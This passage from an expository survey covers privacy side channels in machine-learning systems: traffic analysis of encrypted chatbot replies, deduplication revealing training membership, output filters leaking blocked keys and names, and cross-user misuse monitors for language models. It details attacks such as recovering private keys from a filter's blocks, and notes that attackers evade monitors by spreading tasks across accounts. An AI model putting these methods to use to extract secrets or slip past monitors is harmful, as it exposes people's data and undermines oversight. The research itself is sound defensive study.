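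NetEcho examined seven common arrangements of this kind and found full protection in only one, the chatbots that large vendors such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic run themselves. The table shows how accurately it identified one of ten topics in the others, using token lengths and the number of tokens that arrived together. Guessing would be right 10% of the time.

| Service | Medical questions | Legal questions |
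| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek's own chatbot | 98.2% | 92.9% |
| DeepSeek's interface for developers | 93.7% | 88.7% |
| GPT-4o's interface for developers | 73.0% | 80.7% |
| A chatbot built on GPT | 92.0% | 89.2% |
| A chatbot built on a padded service | 91.6% | 89.6% |
| An open-source server's interface for developers | 87.4% | 85.6% |

GPT-4o's interface usually sent two tokens per packet, so an observer saw only their combined length. The chatbot built on GPT sent tokens separately, and the observer's accuracy on medical questions rose from 73.0% to 92.0%. The researchers ran the last two services themselves on open-source software because few vendors offer padding. Adding padding to the interface could break software that expects the standard format, which the researchers consider a bigger obstacle than the cost of the change.

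Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, collected 60,000 encrypted exchanges with ten open models. They identified the model correctly 97.7% of the time. Using only the encrypted replies, they also identified which of six kinds of task, such as summarising or writing code, an unfamiliar prompt involved. They were right 67.4% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing. The models ran on the researchers' own server, so these results don't show how well the commercial providers' changes work. The classifier also chose from a short list of possible answers, which is much easier than finding one conversation among 10,000.

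They also recorded groups of two to five AI agents, programs that call a model repeatedly to complete a job together. From the agents' traffic with the model, they correctly identified the group's job, out of ten kinds, about 85% of the time. Without any information about packet sizes or data volumes, they were still right 54–59% of the time, because different jobs produce different rhythms of requests and pauses, which even perfect padding would leave visible. An eavesdropper who saw only one agent's traffic could identify the job 66.5% of the time when the agents talked to one another directly, and 78% when a central planner coordinated them.

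## 2022 to 2026: removing duplicate training data reveals what was in it

An eavesdropper on encrypted traffic learns about requests as users make them. Training data can also leak through choices the developer made before training the model, such as which repeated records to delete.

### Why developers remove duplicates

Text from the web is repetitive. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found one garbled 61-word sentence about wedding designs 61,036 times in C4, a widely used collection of web pages. C4's makers had already removed the more obvious repeats. When models trained on such data wrote without a prompt, more than 1% of their output was passages copied from the training data. After thorough deduplication, models copied about a tenth as much and predicted text at least as well. Deduplication also shrank the datasets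 by up to 19%, which made training cheaper.

Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, found that models reproduced a passage that appeared ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as a passage that appeared once. If models copied text in proportion to its frequency, the ratio would be ten. In the paper's tests, deduplication cut the amount of training text a model reproduced by a factor of about 20.

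Near-duplicates cause trouble too. *Merlin* (2026) cites a finding by Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye that a near-duplicate adds about 0.8 times as much to memorisation as an exact copy. To find near-duplicates, a program typically breaks each document into short overlapping strings and estimates S, the share of strings that two documents have in common. Comparing every pair would take too long, so the program compares compact fingerprints and accepts some errors. With the settings in *Nemotron-CC-Math* (2025), which describes a large collection of mathematical web pages, the chance of flagging a pair is

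1 − (1 − S^13)^20

This works out at 99.7% for S = 0.9, 68% for S = 0.8 and 0.2% for S = 0.5.

Deduplication is now standard practice, according to the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), and *FOLD* (2026) calls near-duplicate removal the dominant technique for cleaning text. But *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) found that repetition still accounted for most of the memorisation in models fine-tuned on collections such as emails and chat logs.

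### One record can decide what happens to another

At the USENIX Security conference in August 2024, Debenedetti and colleagues showed that removing duplicate training data to protect privacy can itself leak information. They looked for side channels in the filters on training data, the steps that prepare a user's input, the filters on a model's output, and the monitors that screen queries. They excluded changes to the training algorithm because those would also affect a model on its own.

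They also compared their attacks with physical side channels. Their attacks need only the system's answers, not hardware access or precise measurements. A deduplication program leaks information by working as intended, because removing duplicates requires treating a record differently when a copy exists.

Suppose Alice wants to know whether Bob's photograph is in a training set, and she can add a copy of it to the data. The developer deletes all copies of any image that appears more than once. If Bob's photograph is already there, both copies are deleted; otherwise, the model trains on Alice's copy. Alice later tests the model for signs that it trained on her copy. If she finds none, she concludes that Bob's photograph was already in the data.

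The leak resembles the one in cloud storage, where Alice could see the server skip an upload. Here she can't see the deletion and has to infer it from the model's answers. But this is easier than ordinary membership inference, because models rarely make mistakes on their training data, so a mistake on Alice's copy is good evidence that the model wasn't trained on it.

If the developer keeps one copy of each image instead of deleting every copy, Alice's copy survives about half the time even when Bob's photograph is also in the data. She can then detect at most about half of the photographs that are present.

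Removing near-duplicates gives one record more influence over what stays in the training data. A record can be similar to many others that are not similar to one another. The program would keep all of those others if that record were absent, but when it is present, the program may treat the whole group as duplicates and keep only one.

### Results on small photographs

Debenedetti and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. They chose 250 target images at random and added between one and eight copies or near-copies of each. They then removed duplicates with a popular open-source program and trained image classifiers on the remaining images and a random half of the original training images.

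The table shows the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.01%. The standard attack only queries the finished model. The planting attack, which Tramèr and colleagues had published earlier, also adds a copy of the target to the data, but it was not designed to exploit deduplication.

| Duplicates removed | Standard attack | Earlier planting attack | Attack on deduplication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
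| None | 2.6% | 4.0% | Not applicable |
| Exact copies, all deleted | 2.7% | 79.3% | 98.0% |
| Exact copies, one kept | 2.7% | 31.8% | 40.9% |
| Near-duplicates, one kept | 2.9% | 31.8% | 90.4% |

The gap between 2.7% and 98.0% overstates the effect of deduplication, because the attacker with the higher score could also add data. The planting attack gives a fairer comparison. With one planted copy, its true-positive rate rose from 4.0% without deduplication to 79.3% when the developer deleted all copies. Most of the increase therefore came from deduplication.

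To see what these rates mean when members are rare, suppose that 1,000 of a million candidates are members. Kandpal and colleagues found a similar rate in model-generated text, where about one in a thousand 100-character passages was copied from the training data.

| Attack | Members found, out of 1,000 | Non-members accused | Accusations that are correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact copies, all deleted | 980 | 100 | 91% |
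| Near-duplicates, one kept | 904 | 100 | 90% |
| Exact copies, one kept | 409 | 100 | 80% |
| Standard attack | 27 | 100 | 21% |

Alice would need to plant at least one copy for each of the million candidates, so this is impractical for searching a whole population but suits an attacker with a few chosen targets. If Alice initially puts the chance that Bob's photograph is in the data at one in a thousand, a positive result raises it to 91%.

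Randomization partly protected cloud storage, but Debenedetti and colleagues doubt that it would work as well here. They argue that a random similarity threshold would not stop the attack, because an attacker only needs to know the threshold roughly. Training on a random sample of the data might defeat an attack that relied on one planted copy, but probably not one that used several.

They extended the reasoning to text. If Alice knew everything in a medical form except the diagnosis, she might be able to work out which diagnosis the training data contained, much as she could find Bob's salary through cloud storage. But they reported no measured success rate for text, and the image results may not apply to it. The image classifiers trained on their data 100 times, while language models often train on a document only once or a few times. A single planted passage might affect the model too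 little for Alice to tell whether the developer had deleted it.

### Similar clients in federated learning

The same leak can also reveal whether a person took part in training. In federated learning, each person's device, or client, trains a shared model on its own data and sends back only its proposed changes to the model.

An attacker could pose as many clients and send the same harmful changes from each. A defence called FoolsGold counters this by giving less weight to clients whose changes resemble one another. If Bob is taking part and the attacker joins with data like his, FoolsGold reduces the influence of both. The model then fails to improve on the attacker's data, which reveals that Bob is there.

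Debenedetti and colleagues tested this with five clients, each holding 90 photographs of faces, mostly of one person. The attacker joined with 50 other photographs of the target. By comparing the model's error before and after joining, the attacker was right 85% of the time about whether the target was taking part. Without the side channel, an attacker was right 67.5% of the time, even with an unrealistic amount of information about how the training would go.

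This is weaker evidence than the image results. The researchers tested two targets and repeated each experiment ten times. If they ran each one with and without the target, there were 40 trials, and the two percentages correspond to 34 and 27 correct answers. A real system might also have thousands of clients, some of whom would resemble Bob by chance. Similar coincidences weakened another of their attacks, which targeted a defence that removes suspicious clusters of training images. Only 70.0% of that attack's positive results were correct, because unrelated images had fallen into the same clusters.

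### Private training starts too late

Training with differential privacy does not stop deduplication from revealing what was in the training data, because the privacy guarantee covers only the data that reaches the training algorithm, and deduplication has already changed that data.

To measure the effect, Debenedetti and colleagues added 256 near-duplicates of one CIFAR-10 image. They deduplicated the data with and without that image, then trained 128 models with differential privacy. Deduplication increased the difference between the two datasets from one record to 256.

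An auditor can test a claimed ε with the inequality that defines differential privacy. If an attack has a true-positive rate of 50% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, then e^ε must be at least about 500, so ε must be at least 6.2. Debenedetti and colleagues used their attack's error rates this way.

| ε according to the training algorithm | ε of the whole system, at least | e^ε as reported | e^ε of the whole system, at least |
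| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 7.5 | 2.7 | 1,800 |
| 1.5 | 17 | 4.5 | 24 million |
| 3 | 22 | 20 | 3.6 billion |

The larger figures must also depend on a statistical model of the attack's scores, because counting errors across 128 trained models can't measure a true-positive rate 24 million times the false-positive rate. Their exact values therefore deserve some caution. The underlying problem doesn't depend on those values, because the proof for the training algorithm covers datasets that differ in one record, and these datasets differed in 256.

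A developer could try to correct for this with group privacy, which extends the guarantee to datasets that differ in k records. Changing the records one at a time applies the inequality k times, and each step multiplies the limit by e^ε, so ε becomes kε. With ε = 1 and 256 records, the new ε is 256, and e^256 has 112 digits. The allowance δ also grows. It started at 0.00001 in this experiment, and at ε = 1 it would pass 1 after 13 records, at which point the guarantee no longer limits anything.

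The real privacy loss is therefore somewhere between the reported ε of 1, which is too low, and the group privacy bound, which is valid but too high to be useful here.

Leaving the duplicates in doesn't restore the guarantee either. If Bob's record appears ten times, removing Bob changes ten records, and group privacy multiplies his ε by ten.

Google faced this problem with VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter language model trained entirely with differential privacy. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports ε of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, but this guarantee covers the sequences as they stood after Google had filtered, selected and packed the documents. Some documents could enter the training data up to seven times, and the guarantee counts each repeated sequence as a separate record. For a sequence that appears seven times, group privacy gives ε = 14, which raises e^ε from 7.4 to 1.2 million.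 The tokeniser was not private. Google still found no memorised text when it tested the model on about a million training samples.

### How much privacy deduplication costs

Debenedetti and colleagues still recommend deduplication because they consider the privacy risks of repeated data far worse. The evidence supports this recommendation for most developers. Models can output memorised text in response to ordinary requests, and deduplication reduces this by a factor of ten or more for everybody in the data. To use the side channel, an attacker must choose a target, already have most or all of the target's record, and be able to add to the training data. But a developer who promises differential privacy must protect against that attacker too.

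*Provable Privacy with Non-Private Pre-Processing* (Hu, Sanyal and Schölkopf, 2024) tries to calculate the privacy loss from data preparation instead of measuring it through attacks. It splits the sensitivity of the preparation step into two parts: how many other records can change when one record changes, and how far any of them can move. Its bound depends on the product of the two.

This works well when a step changes many records slightly. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 records, 50 of them with a missing value, and the developer fills each gap with the average of the known values. Changing one record can shift that average slightly, which changes all 50 filled-in values. For a simple private calculation that adds one kind of random noise to its result, group privacy would multiply ε by 51, while Hu and colleagues' bound multiplies it by only about 1.1.

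Deduplication can't benefit in the same way, because it either keeps a record or removes it. For the same kind of calculation, their bound is

total ε = ε × (1 + p)

where p is the largest number of other records that one change can affect. They set p at twice the size of the largest cluster of near-duplicates, since replacing a record can disturb one cluster by taking the old record out and another by putting the new one in. If no cluster has more than five records, p is 10 and an ε of 0.1 becomes 1.1. Group privacy would give the same answer, so the improvement comes from assuming that clusters are small.

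To support that assumption, Hu and colleagues cite Lee and colleagues' finding that near-duplicates typically make up less than a tenth of a text dataset. But a small share of duplicates can still include a large cluster. Near-duplicates made up only 3.04% of C4, and most clusters were pairs, but one cluster had 250,933 documents. For a cluster that size, the formula would raise an ε of 0.1 to about 50,000. The comparison is imperfect, because Lee and colleagues link documents in chains, while the proof considers only clusters that are well separated from everything else.

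The bound also depends on assumptions about the private calculation, such as a limit on how much its result can change when the data changes slightly. The paper's summary of guarantees has no entry for deduplication combined with the usual method of private training, which uses a random batch of records at each step.

Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is no better than group privacy when many records are similar to one new record but not to one another. They note that Debenedetti and colleagues used a similar dataset, but they call such datasets pathological and rarely of practical interest. That is reasonable for data that arose by accident, but someone who can add records can create such a dataset on purpose, and differential privacy is supposed to hold for every dataset.

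They suggest using an existing method, propose-test-release, for such cases. The developer proposes a limit on the sensitivity, then uses a noisy test to check how many records would have to change before the data broke that limit. If that number is too small, the developer refuses to produce a result. The noise keeps the refusal from revealing much about any one record. Hu and colleagues worked out the details for a different preparation step and said the same principles apply to others. An attacker who planted enough records might be able to force a refusal during deduplication, which would protect privacy but leave the developer without a model.

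### Making the earlier steps private

Most research on differential privacy has started at the point when people hand over their data. *Centering Policy and Practice* (2024) called for more work on the effects of sampling, editing and filling in missing values.

*Tight End-to-End Accounting for Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (Ganev, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026) makes the preparation private as well. Its system generates artificial tables that resemble a real one. It must first divide numbers into ranges and decide which categories to include, and both choices depend on people's records. The system adds noise to these steps and counts them towards the same total ε as the rest. The tests assigned 10% of the privacy budget to preparation and 90% to generating the table. On datasets that were mostly numbers, accuracy was lower than with data already divided into ranges. The method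 doesn't cover deduplication.

Choosing training data can reveal which records are in a private collection, even when the model is never trained on them. In *Curation Leaks*, Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues (2026) studied a setting in which developers use a small private collection, such as medical images, to select similar images from a large public one, then train only on the selected images. By adding a few images to the public collection, an attacker could identify up to 21.4% of the private records at a false-positive rate of 1%. The researchers checked separately that the added images left a detectable trace in a trained model, then assumed that the attacker could see which of them the developer had selected. If only one candidate in a thousand were in the private collection, about 2% of the attacker's identifications would be correct, so this attack too mainly threatens people the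 attacker already suspects are in the collection.

The leak depended on how much influence each private image had. Some developers score each public image by its closest match in the private collection, so a single private image can determine the score. Others average over the whole collection, so each private image has less influence as the collection grows. Averaging protected large collections well but gave small ones little protection.

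Wahdany and colleagues then added noise to the selection step. Without noise, closest-match selection had exposed 98.4% of the private records, at a false-positive rate of 1%, to an attacker who could see the scores. With noise at ε = 10, the figure fell to 1.1%, almost the same as guessing. The proof alone guarantees much less protection, because its bound scales with e^10, which is about 22,000.

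## 2023 to 2026: output filters reveal what they are built to block

Deduplication makes a model less likely to repeat its training data but can't guarantee that it never will, so some developers also block output that matches the training data. The filter needs its own record of that data to recognise a match, so what it blocks depends on the data even if the model never learned it.

### Checking each token against the training text

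In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) developed memorisation-free decoding, which checks text as the model writes it. A program indexes the short sequences in the training data, such as every run of ten tokens. Before the model adds a token, the program looks up the sequence the token would complete. If that sequence is in the index, the program sets the token's probability to zero, so the model chooses another.

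Suppose the index holds sequences of four words, and one of them is "under the blue pot". A model that has written "Look under the blue" can't add "pot", so it might write "mat" instead. Alternatively, the filter could wait for the whole answer and have the model generate another if the first matches the training data. But a model that assigns a very high probability to a memorised passage may produce it every time, leaving the user without an answer.

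Searching hundreds of gigabytes before each token would be too slow, so the index is a Bloom filter, a long row of bits that all start at 0. For each sequence in the training data, the program calculates several positions in the row and sets those bits to 1. Say one sequence sets bits 3, 8 and 14, and another sets bits 5, 8 and 11. To check a new sequence, the program calculates its positions and reads the bits there. If the positions are 3, 9 and 14, bit 9 is still 0, so the sequence can't be in the index. If they are 3, 5 and 11, all three bits are 1, and the program blocks the sequence even though nobody added it.

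A Bloom filter therefore blocks every sequence stored in it, but it sometimes also blocks one that isn't. If half the bits are 1 and each sequence maps to ten positions, this happens about once in every 1,000 checks of sequences that aren't stored.

An index of all ten-token sequences in the Pile, a public collection of about 800 gigabytes of text, would take 40.5 gigabytes. Ippolito and colleagues reduced this to 1.6 gigabytes by keeping only repeated sequences, since models mostly memorise repeated text. In their experiments, the index held sequences that occurred at least ten times.

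### Why a missing text is weaker evidence

*PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) distinguishes between reproducing training text and revealing that a model trained on it. Memorisation-free decoding prevents exact reproduction but makes it easier to find out what was in the training data. If the filter's index covers all the training text, any long enough passage the system writes was not in the training data, because the filter would have blocked it. Debenedetti and colleagues compare this to impossible differential cryptanalysis, in which an attacker rules out guesses about a cipher's internal state that would make the observed result impossible.

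The test works only if models can write more than the exact passages they trained on. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) reports that a model can complete a passage word for word even when no exact match was in its training data.

When the system doesn't write the passage, the filter may have blocked it, or the model may have generated other words anyway. Suppose an observer initially estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance that a passage is in the index. The table shows the observer's estimate after one attempt.

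| Chance that the model writes the passage if nothing stops it | Estimate if the passage appears | Estimate if it doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 0% | 0.14% |
| 90% | 0% | 1% |
| 99% | 0% | 9% |
| 99.9% | 0% | 50% |

A missing passage is strong evidence of filtering only if the model would almost certainly have written it otherwise. Debenedetti and colleagues found ways to make the model more likely to write a chosen passage. The evidence is also stronger when users can switch the filter off, because they can then see what the model writes without it.

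Repeated attempts help when the model chooses its words at random, but they can't correct the index's errors, because an accidental match recurs on every attempt. If one sequence in 1,000 matches by accident, the observer's estimate can't rise above about 50%, however many attempts fail.

A passage's appearance in the output proves only that the passage isn't in the filter's index. With the smaller index that Ippolito and colleagues tested, the training data could still contain the passage up to nine times.

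### Dating Copilot's training data

GitHub Copilot is a program that suggests code as a programmer types. GitHub (2021) studied how often Copilot repeated its training code, and an automatic check flagged 473 cases for closer review. A year later the company let users block suggestions of 150 or more characters, not counting spaces and line breaks, that matched public code (GitHub, *Preview*, 2022). This was the only widely used filter Debenedetti and colleagues knew of that checked output against all the training data.

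They tested it on tqdm, a popular programming library that displays progress bars. They took a random sample of the changes its developers had made over time and checked whether Copilot could write the new code with the filter on. If it could, they classed the code as absent from the training data.

The share of changes they classed as absent rose noticeably in October 2021, and Copilot could write the code from every later change they tested. They inferred that the training data probably ran up to that month, which was also the cutoff for other OpenAI models of the time.

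They also classed some earlier changes as absent, apparently by mistake. GitHub had not published how the filter worked, and the filter seemed to accept approximate matches, so any single result could be wrong. The date is more reliable because it comes from a pattern across many changes. The experiment exposed a fact about how the product was made, but it did not expose anyone's private code, because Copilot had trained on public code.

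### Keys that the model had never learned

Debenedetti and colleagues ran a simulation with GPT-Neo, a family of open language models, to test whether a filter could reveal an entire secret. They built a Bloom filter from all the 20-token sequences in GPT-Neo's training data, then added 1,000 private keys of a kind people use to log in to servers. The models had never trained on these keys, so no attack on a model alone could have recovered them.

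The simulated attacker knew the standard first line of every key of this type and recovered the rest one token at a time by inferring which continuations the filter blocked. The same divide-and-conquer approach worked against padding checks in encrypted messages.

Each test of a possible next token was right more than 99.9% of the time. But there were more than 10,000 possible tokens at each step, so an error rate of 0.1% could leave about ten wrong candidates. After choosing a wrong candidate, the attacker eventually found that no further token seemed to match the index, and could then go back and try another.

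| Model | Keys recovered | Average number of queries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-Neo, 125 million parameters | 90.3% | 376,000 |
| GPT-Neo, 1.3 billion parameters | 90.0% | 338,000 |
| GPT-Neo, 2.7 billion parameters | 89.8% | 344,000 |

The success rate was almost the same for all three models, although the largest had more than 20 times as many parameters as the smallest. Larger models usually memorise more, but none of these models had memorised the keys. The filter's decisions on the text they proposed revealed the keys.

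At ten queries a second, 340,000 queries would take about nine and a half hours, which is practical if the provider neither limits the queries nor notices them. But the simulation assumed a complete index with exact matching, which favours the attacker. An index of repeated text would not include a key that appeared only once, so the filter couldn't reveal it. That filter also wouldn't stop a model that had memorised the key from writing it.

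### Why the sensitivity has no limit

A filter that blocks every exact match can't be differentially private in any useful sense. Consider two datasets that are identical except that one contains Bob's key. Suppose the same model would write the key with probability p if nothing stopped it, and let S be the set of outputs that contain the key. The probability of S is p if the key is not in the index and 0 if it is. The definition of differential privacy then requires

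p ≤ e^ε × 0 + δ

So δ must be at least p, however large ε is. If the model would write the key 90% of the time, δ is at least 0.9, which is almost no guarantee. Debenedetti and colleagues call the filter's sensitivity unbounded, because one record can determine whether a particular output is possible.

Training the model with differential privacy doesn't solve the problem, because the filter checks an index of the original data before every token.

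The filter could randomly let some matching text through. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, the system would have to write Bob's key at least 37% as often as it would if the key were not in the index, which defeats the purpose of the filter. With ε = 5, that minimum falls below 1%, but the privacy guarantee is weak because adding the key to the index could change the probability of an output by a factor of up to e^5, or about 148.

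### The cost of recovering a vocabulary

A tokeniser can also reveal something about the text used to build it. The vocabulary of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, includes several Reddit usernames, such as "TheNitromeFan", probably because they appeared often in the data. This matters little when the data is public, but a vocabulary built from medical records could contain unusual private terms.

Some companies keep their tokenisers secret, but Debenedetti and colleagues showed that a model's answers can reveal the tokeniser's vocabulary. A model can read only a limited number of tokens at once, so whether a text fits depends on how the tokeniser splits it. They used this to recover GPT-2's entire vocabulary, but it took 819,869,857 queries, which would take about three months at 100 queries a second.

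Learning how the tokeniser splits a particular text takes far fewer queries, roughly 30,000 per megabyte. That might be enough to tell whether one company has copied another's tokeniser, which is a more realistic use than recovering the whole vocabulary.

### The names ChatGPT wouldn't write

A single message was enough to find a name on one of ChatGPT's block lists. At the end of November 2024, users noticed that the chatbot stopped when it tried to write the name "David Mayer". It displayed the error "I'm unable to produce a response" and ended the conversation (Cuthbertson, 2024, *ChatGPT refuses to say one specific name*).

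People soon found five more names with the same effect. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* lists them as Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. Hood, an Australian mayor, had threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 over false statements about him. About a month after the threat, a Techdirt reader noticed that Hood's name broke ChatGPT, so the block had been visible for well over a year before it became news.

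Users worked out some of the filter's rules from its behaviour. IFLScience's *ChatGPT Won't Say The Name David Mayer* reported that ChatGPT would write "David Meyer" and other spellings normally, which suggests that the filter looked for exact matches. In tests for 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'*, the error also appeared when the question did not contain the name but the answer would have, so the filter probably checked the model's output.

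These blocks were much stronger evidence than a missing passage in the earlier table. ChatGPT will repeat almost any name on request, so the model's usual word choice was unlikely to explain them. The error also looked different from an ordinary refusal, just as some web servers once returned a distinct error for badly formatted messages. An ordinary refusal would have made the filter harder to recognise, but users could still have compared the blocked names with others.

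Moon (2026) reported a more ambiguous case in *ChatGPT is now refusing requests to write in famous authors' styles*. These refusals could come from the model's training, its standing instructions or a separate filter, and users who see only the refusal may not be able to tell which.

The errors showed which names ChatGPT was blocking but not why. Many people suspected that the men had asked OpenAI to remove their data under European privacy law. Turley told 404 Media that he didn't know the reason and had not sued OpenAI. The New York Times' lawsuit against OpenAI cites both professors' work, so 404 Media also tried the names of other writers it cites, and none caused an error.

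OpenAI confirmed on 3 December that its internal privacy tools had flagged "David Mayer", according to a TechCrunch report quoted by Mind Matters. OpenAI had unblocked that name by then, but The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reported that the other five still caused errors. Some users pointed out that trying to hide a name can draw attention to it. The privacy tool had led strangers to speculate about who the people it was meant to protect were and what they wanted to hide.

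### Looser matching and public indexes

Exact matching lets through text that differs by only a word or a punctuation mark. Ippolito and colleagues found that, by a looser measure, models reproduced up to twice as much training text as exact matching detects. They warned that the looser measure could count text that a person wouldn't consider copied.

A filter that also blocks similar text reduces this copying. It also makes a block harder to interpret, because any of several similar passages could have caused it. But text that passes the filter then reveals more, because if the filter works as intended, the data contains neither that text nor anything close to it. *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs* (2026) describes inferring secrets in a prompt even from output that contains no close copy of them.

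Short sequences in the index make the filter block common phrases, but long ones let the model copy more before the filter stops it.

GitHub (2023) announced a new version of the filter that checks each suggestion, with about 150 characters of surrounding code, against an index of public code on GitHub. According to GitHub's current documentation, the index excludes private code and the company refreshes it every few months. If somebody repeated the tqdm experiment now, a sudden change in the results might therefore show when GitHub last updated the index, not when the model's training data ended.

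Copilot users can still block matching suggestions, or allow them and see the code's source and licence. Some versions don't offer blocking and always show the source, according to GitHub's *Find matching code*. Matches typically occur in less than 1% of suggestions.

A filter that checks only public code can reveal much less, and showing the source of the matching code already discloses the match. Some privacy risk remains because the index can still contain code that its owner has deleted since the last update.

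This approach works only if the text the filter blocks is public. A hospital that trained a model on patients' notes would have to put those notes in the index to block exact copies, and the filter could then reveal which notes were there. The hospital could instead train the model with differential privacy and leave out the filter, but the model would be somewhat less accurate and there would still be a small chance of it repeating a patient's note.

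## 2022 to 2026: query monitors that compare requests across users

Some query monitors compare requests across accounts to catch people who spread misuse over several accounts. The monitor's decision about one person's request may then depend on another person's request, so an outsider who sees the decision may learn what someone else asked.

### How Blacklight recognises related queries

*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020; a version appeared at a USENIX conference in 2022) describes a query monitor for image classifiers that compares requests across users. The monitor defends against attackers who make tiny changes to a picture until the classifier mislabels it. An attacker who can see only the classifier's answers usually has to submit between a thousand and a million slightly different versions of the picture.

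If a monitor bans the account that sent the flagged queries, the attacker can continue from other accounts without losing any progress. A ban is also a harsh penalty for an innocent user flagged by mistake. Blacklight instead stores a fingerprint of every query from every user and rejects any query that closely resembles an earlier one.

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, three for each pixel. Blacklight rounds these numbers, which removes the smallest changes, and puts them in a row. It then takes numbers 1 to 20, numbers 2 to 21 and so on, which gives 3,053 overlapping groups. It computes a hash of each group combined with a secret random value, and keeps the 50 hashes that come first in numerical order.

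Changing one number in the image affects at most 20 of the 3,053 hashes and, on average, fewer than one of the 50 in the fingerprint. Two versions of the same picture therefore have nearly the same fingerprint, while the fingerprints of unrelated pictures share almost no hashes. Blacklight rejects a query if its fingerprint shares more than a set number of hashes, such as 25, with any stored fingerprint.

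Li and colleagues tested Blacklight against five kinds of attack. It detected every attack, usually within two to six queries, and no attack succeeded when Blacklight rejected all the queries it detected. To save space, the operator can delete the fingerprints every day or two and choose a new secret value.

### A rejection reveals an earlier query

The same rule lets an observer check whether anyone else has submitted a particular image. The observer submits a copy, and if the service rejects it, the service has probably received that image, or a very similar one, since it last deleted its fingerprints.

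Debenedetti and colleagues tested this on an image classifier, not a language model. They used 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs to represent other users' queries and another 1,000 that nobody had submitted. When they queried all 2,000, Blacklight rejected every photograph in the first set and none in the second.

Even with no errors on 1,000 images, the true false-positive rate could be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence. If only one candidate in a thousand had really been submitted, that rate would produce about three false accusations for every correct one. The real rate is probably lower, because the observer gets a false positive only when the monitor wrongly rejects a new image, and developers try to make such false alarms rare. Fewer false alarms also make a rejection stronger evidence that the image had been submitted before.

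Storing hashes instead of images doesn't prevent the leak, because the service does the comparison for anyone who submits a picture. Like Alice in cloud storage, the observer needs a copy of the image or something close to it, can't tell who sent the original, and can't repeat the test. Deleting the fingerprints daily limits how far back the observer can look, but a rejection then also shows that the image arrived within the past day.

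### Stolen models and generated essays

Some monitors try to detect model theft, in which someone trains a copy of a model on its answers to many queries. These monitors look for queries that closely resemble one another, or for long runs of unusual ones. Debenedetti and colleagues knew of none that combined queries from different users, so an attacker could evade them all by using several accounts. They argue, without testing this, that pooling the queries would fix the weakness but create a leak similar to Blacklight's. The leak might be weaker in a monitor that reacts only to a pattern across many queries, since a single query would have less influence on the decision.

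A detector of machine-written text can leak in much the same way. *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (Krishna, Song and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a provider store everything its model writes. A teacher could then submit a suspicious essay, and the provider would search for stored text with similar content.

The search worked well even after another program had reworded the text. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it identified 97.8% of the most heavily reworded answers from one model, compared with 55.8% for the best alternative, a watermark (a statistical pattern hidden in the choice of words). With 15 million stored texts, the search still found 97.3% of reworded passages in the style of books and 80.4% of those in the style of Wikipedia.

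Krishna and colleagues acknowledged that the detector partly exposes the stored text of all users. An answer can repeat private details from a user's prompt, and an observer could use membership inference to check for them. Because the search tolerates rewording, the observer wouldn't need the exact text. But at a false-positive rate of 1%, if only one candidate text in a thousand was in the database, about one match in eleven would be correct. The detector is also unreliable on short passages, and found less than a quarter of reworded passages that were 20 tokens long.

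They suggested restricting the detector to trusted users such as teachers, limiting the number of searches, and returning only a yes or no instead of the matching text. Restricting access would reduce the number of possible observers, but a yes or no is still enough for membership inference. Teachers need that same answer, so the provider can't hide it without making the detector useless. They also mentioned differential privacy but didn't work out a method.

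They also suggested letting teachers search only the period when students were working on an assignment. This would make the search faster, but a match would reveal roughly when the model wrote the text.

### Separate histories or a shared one

A monitor can avoid revealing one user's requests to another by keeping each user's history separate. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) tested a monitor for language models that saves up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests and has a second model read them together. With Llama-3-70B as the second model, the area under the curve rose from 0.71 for single requests to 0.86 for whole histories. The method relies on the provider being able to trace all of a person's requests to one user, so it misses someone who divides a task among several accounts.

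*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for attacks spread across accounts. It gives each request a suspicion score and groups requests with similar meanings, whichever account they came from. When a group contains enough suspicious requests, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together and decides whether to refuse the latest request.

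The researchers mixed simulated cyberattacks, each divided among several accounts, with harmless conversations. They compared their monitor with one that judged each conversation alone.

| Harmless conversations for each harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | Separate | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Pooled | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Separate | 55% | 1.47% |
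| 100 | Pooled | 65.8% | 1.47% |

Pooling caught more attacks at similar false-positive rates, but both monitors did worse when harmful conversations were rarer. A false-positive rate of 1.47% would mean refusing 14,700 of every million harmless conversations. Brown and colleagues say their monitor helps with divided attacks but doesn't solve the problem.

In *TwinGate*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) assume that the provider can't link requests to users. Their monitor keeps one store of past requests from all users. If a new request means nearly the same as an old one, TwinGate repeats its earlier decision. Otherwise, it refuses any request that seems to serve the same harmful purpose as one already in the store.

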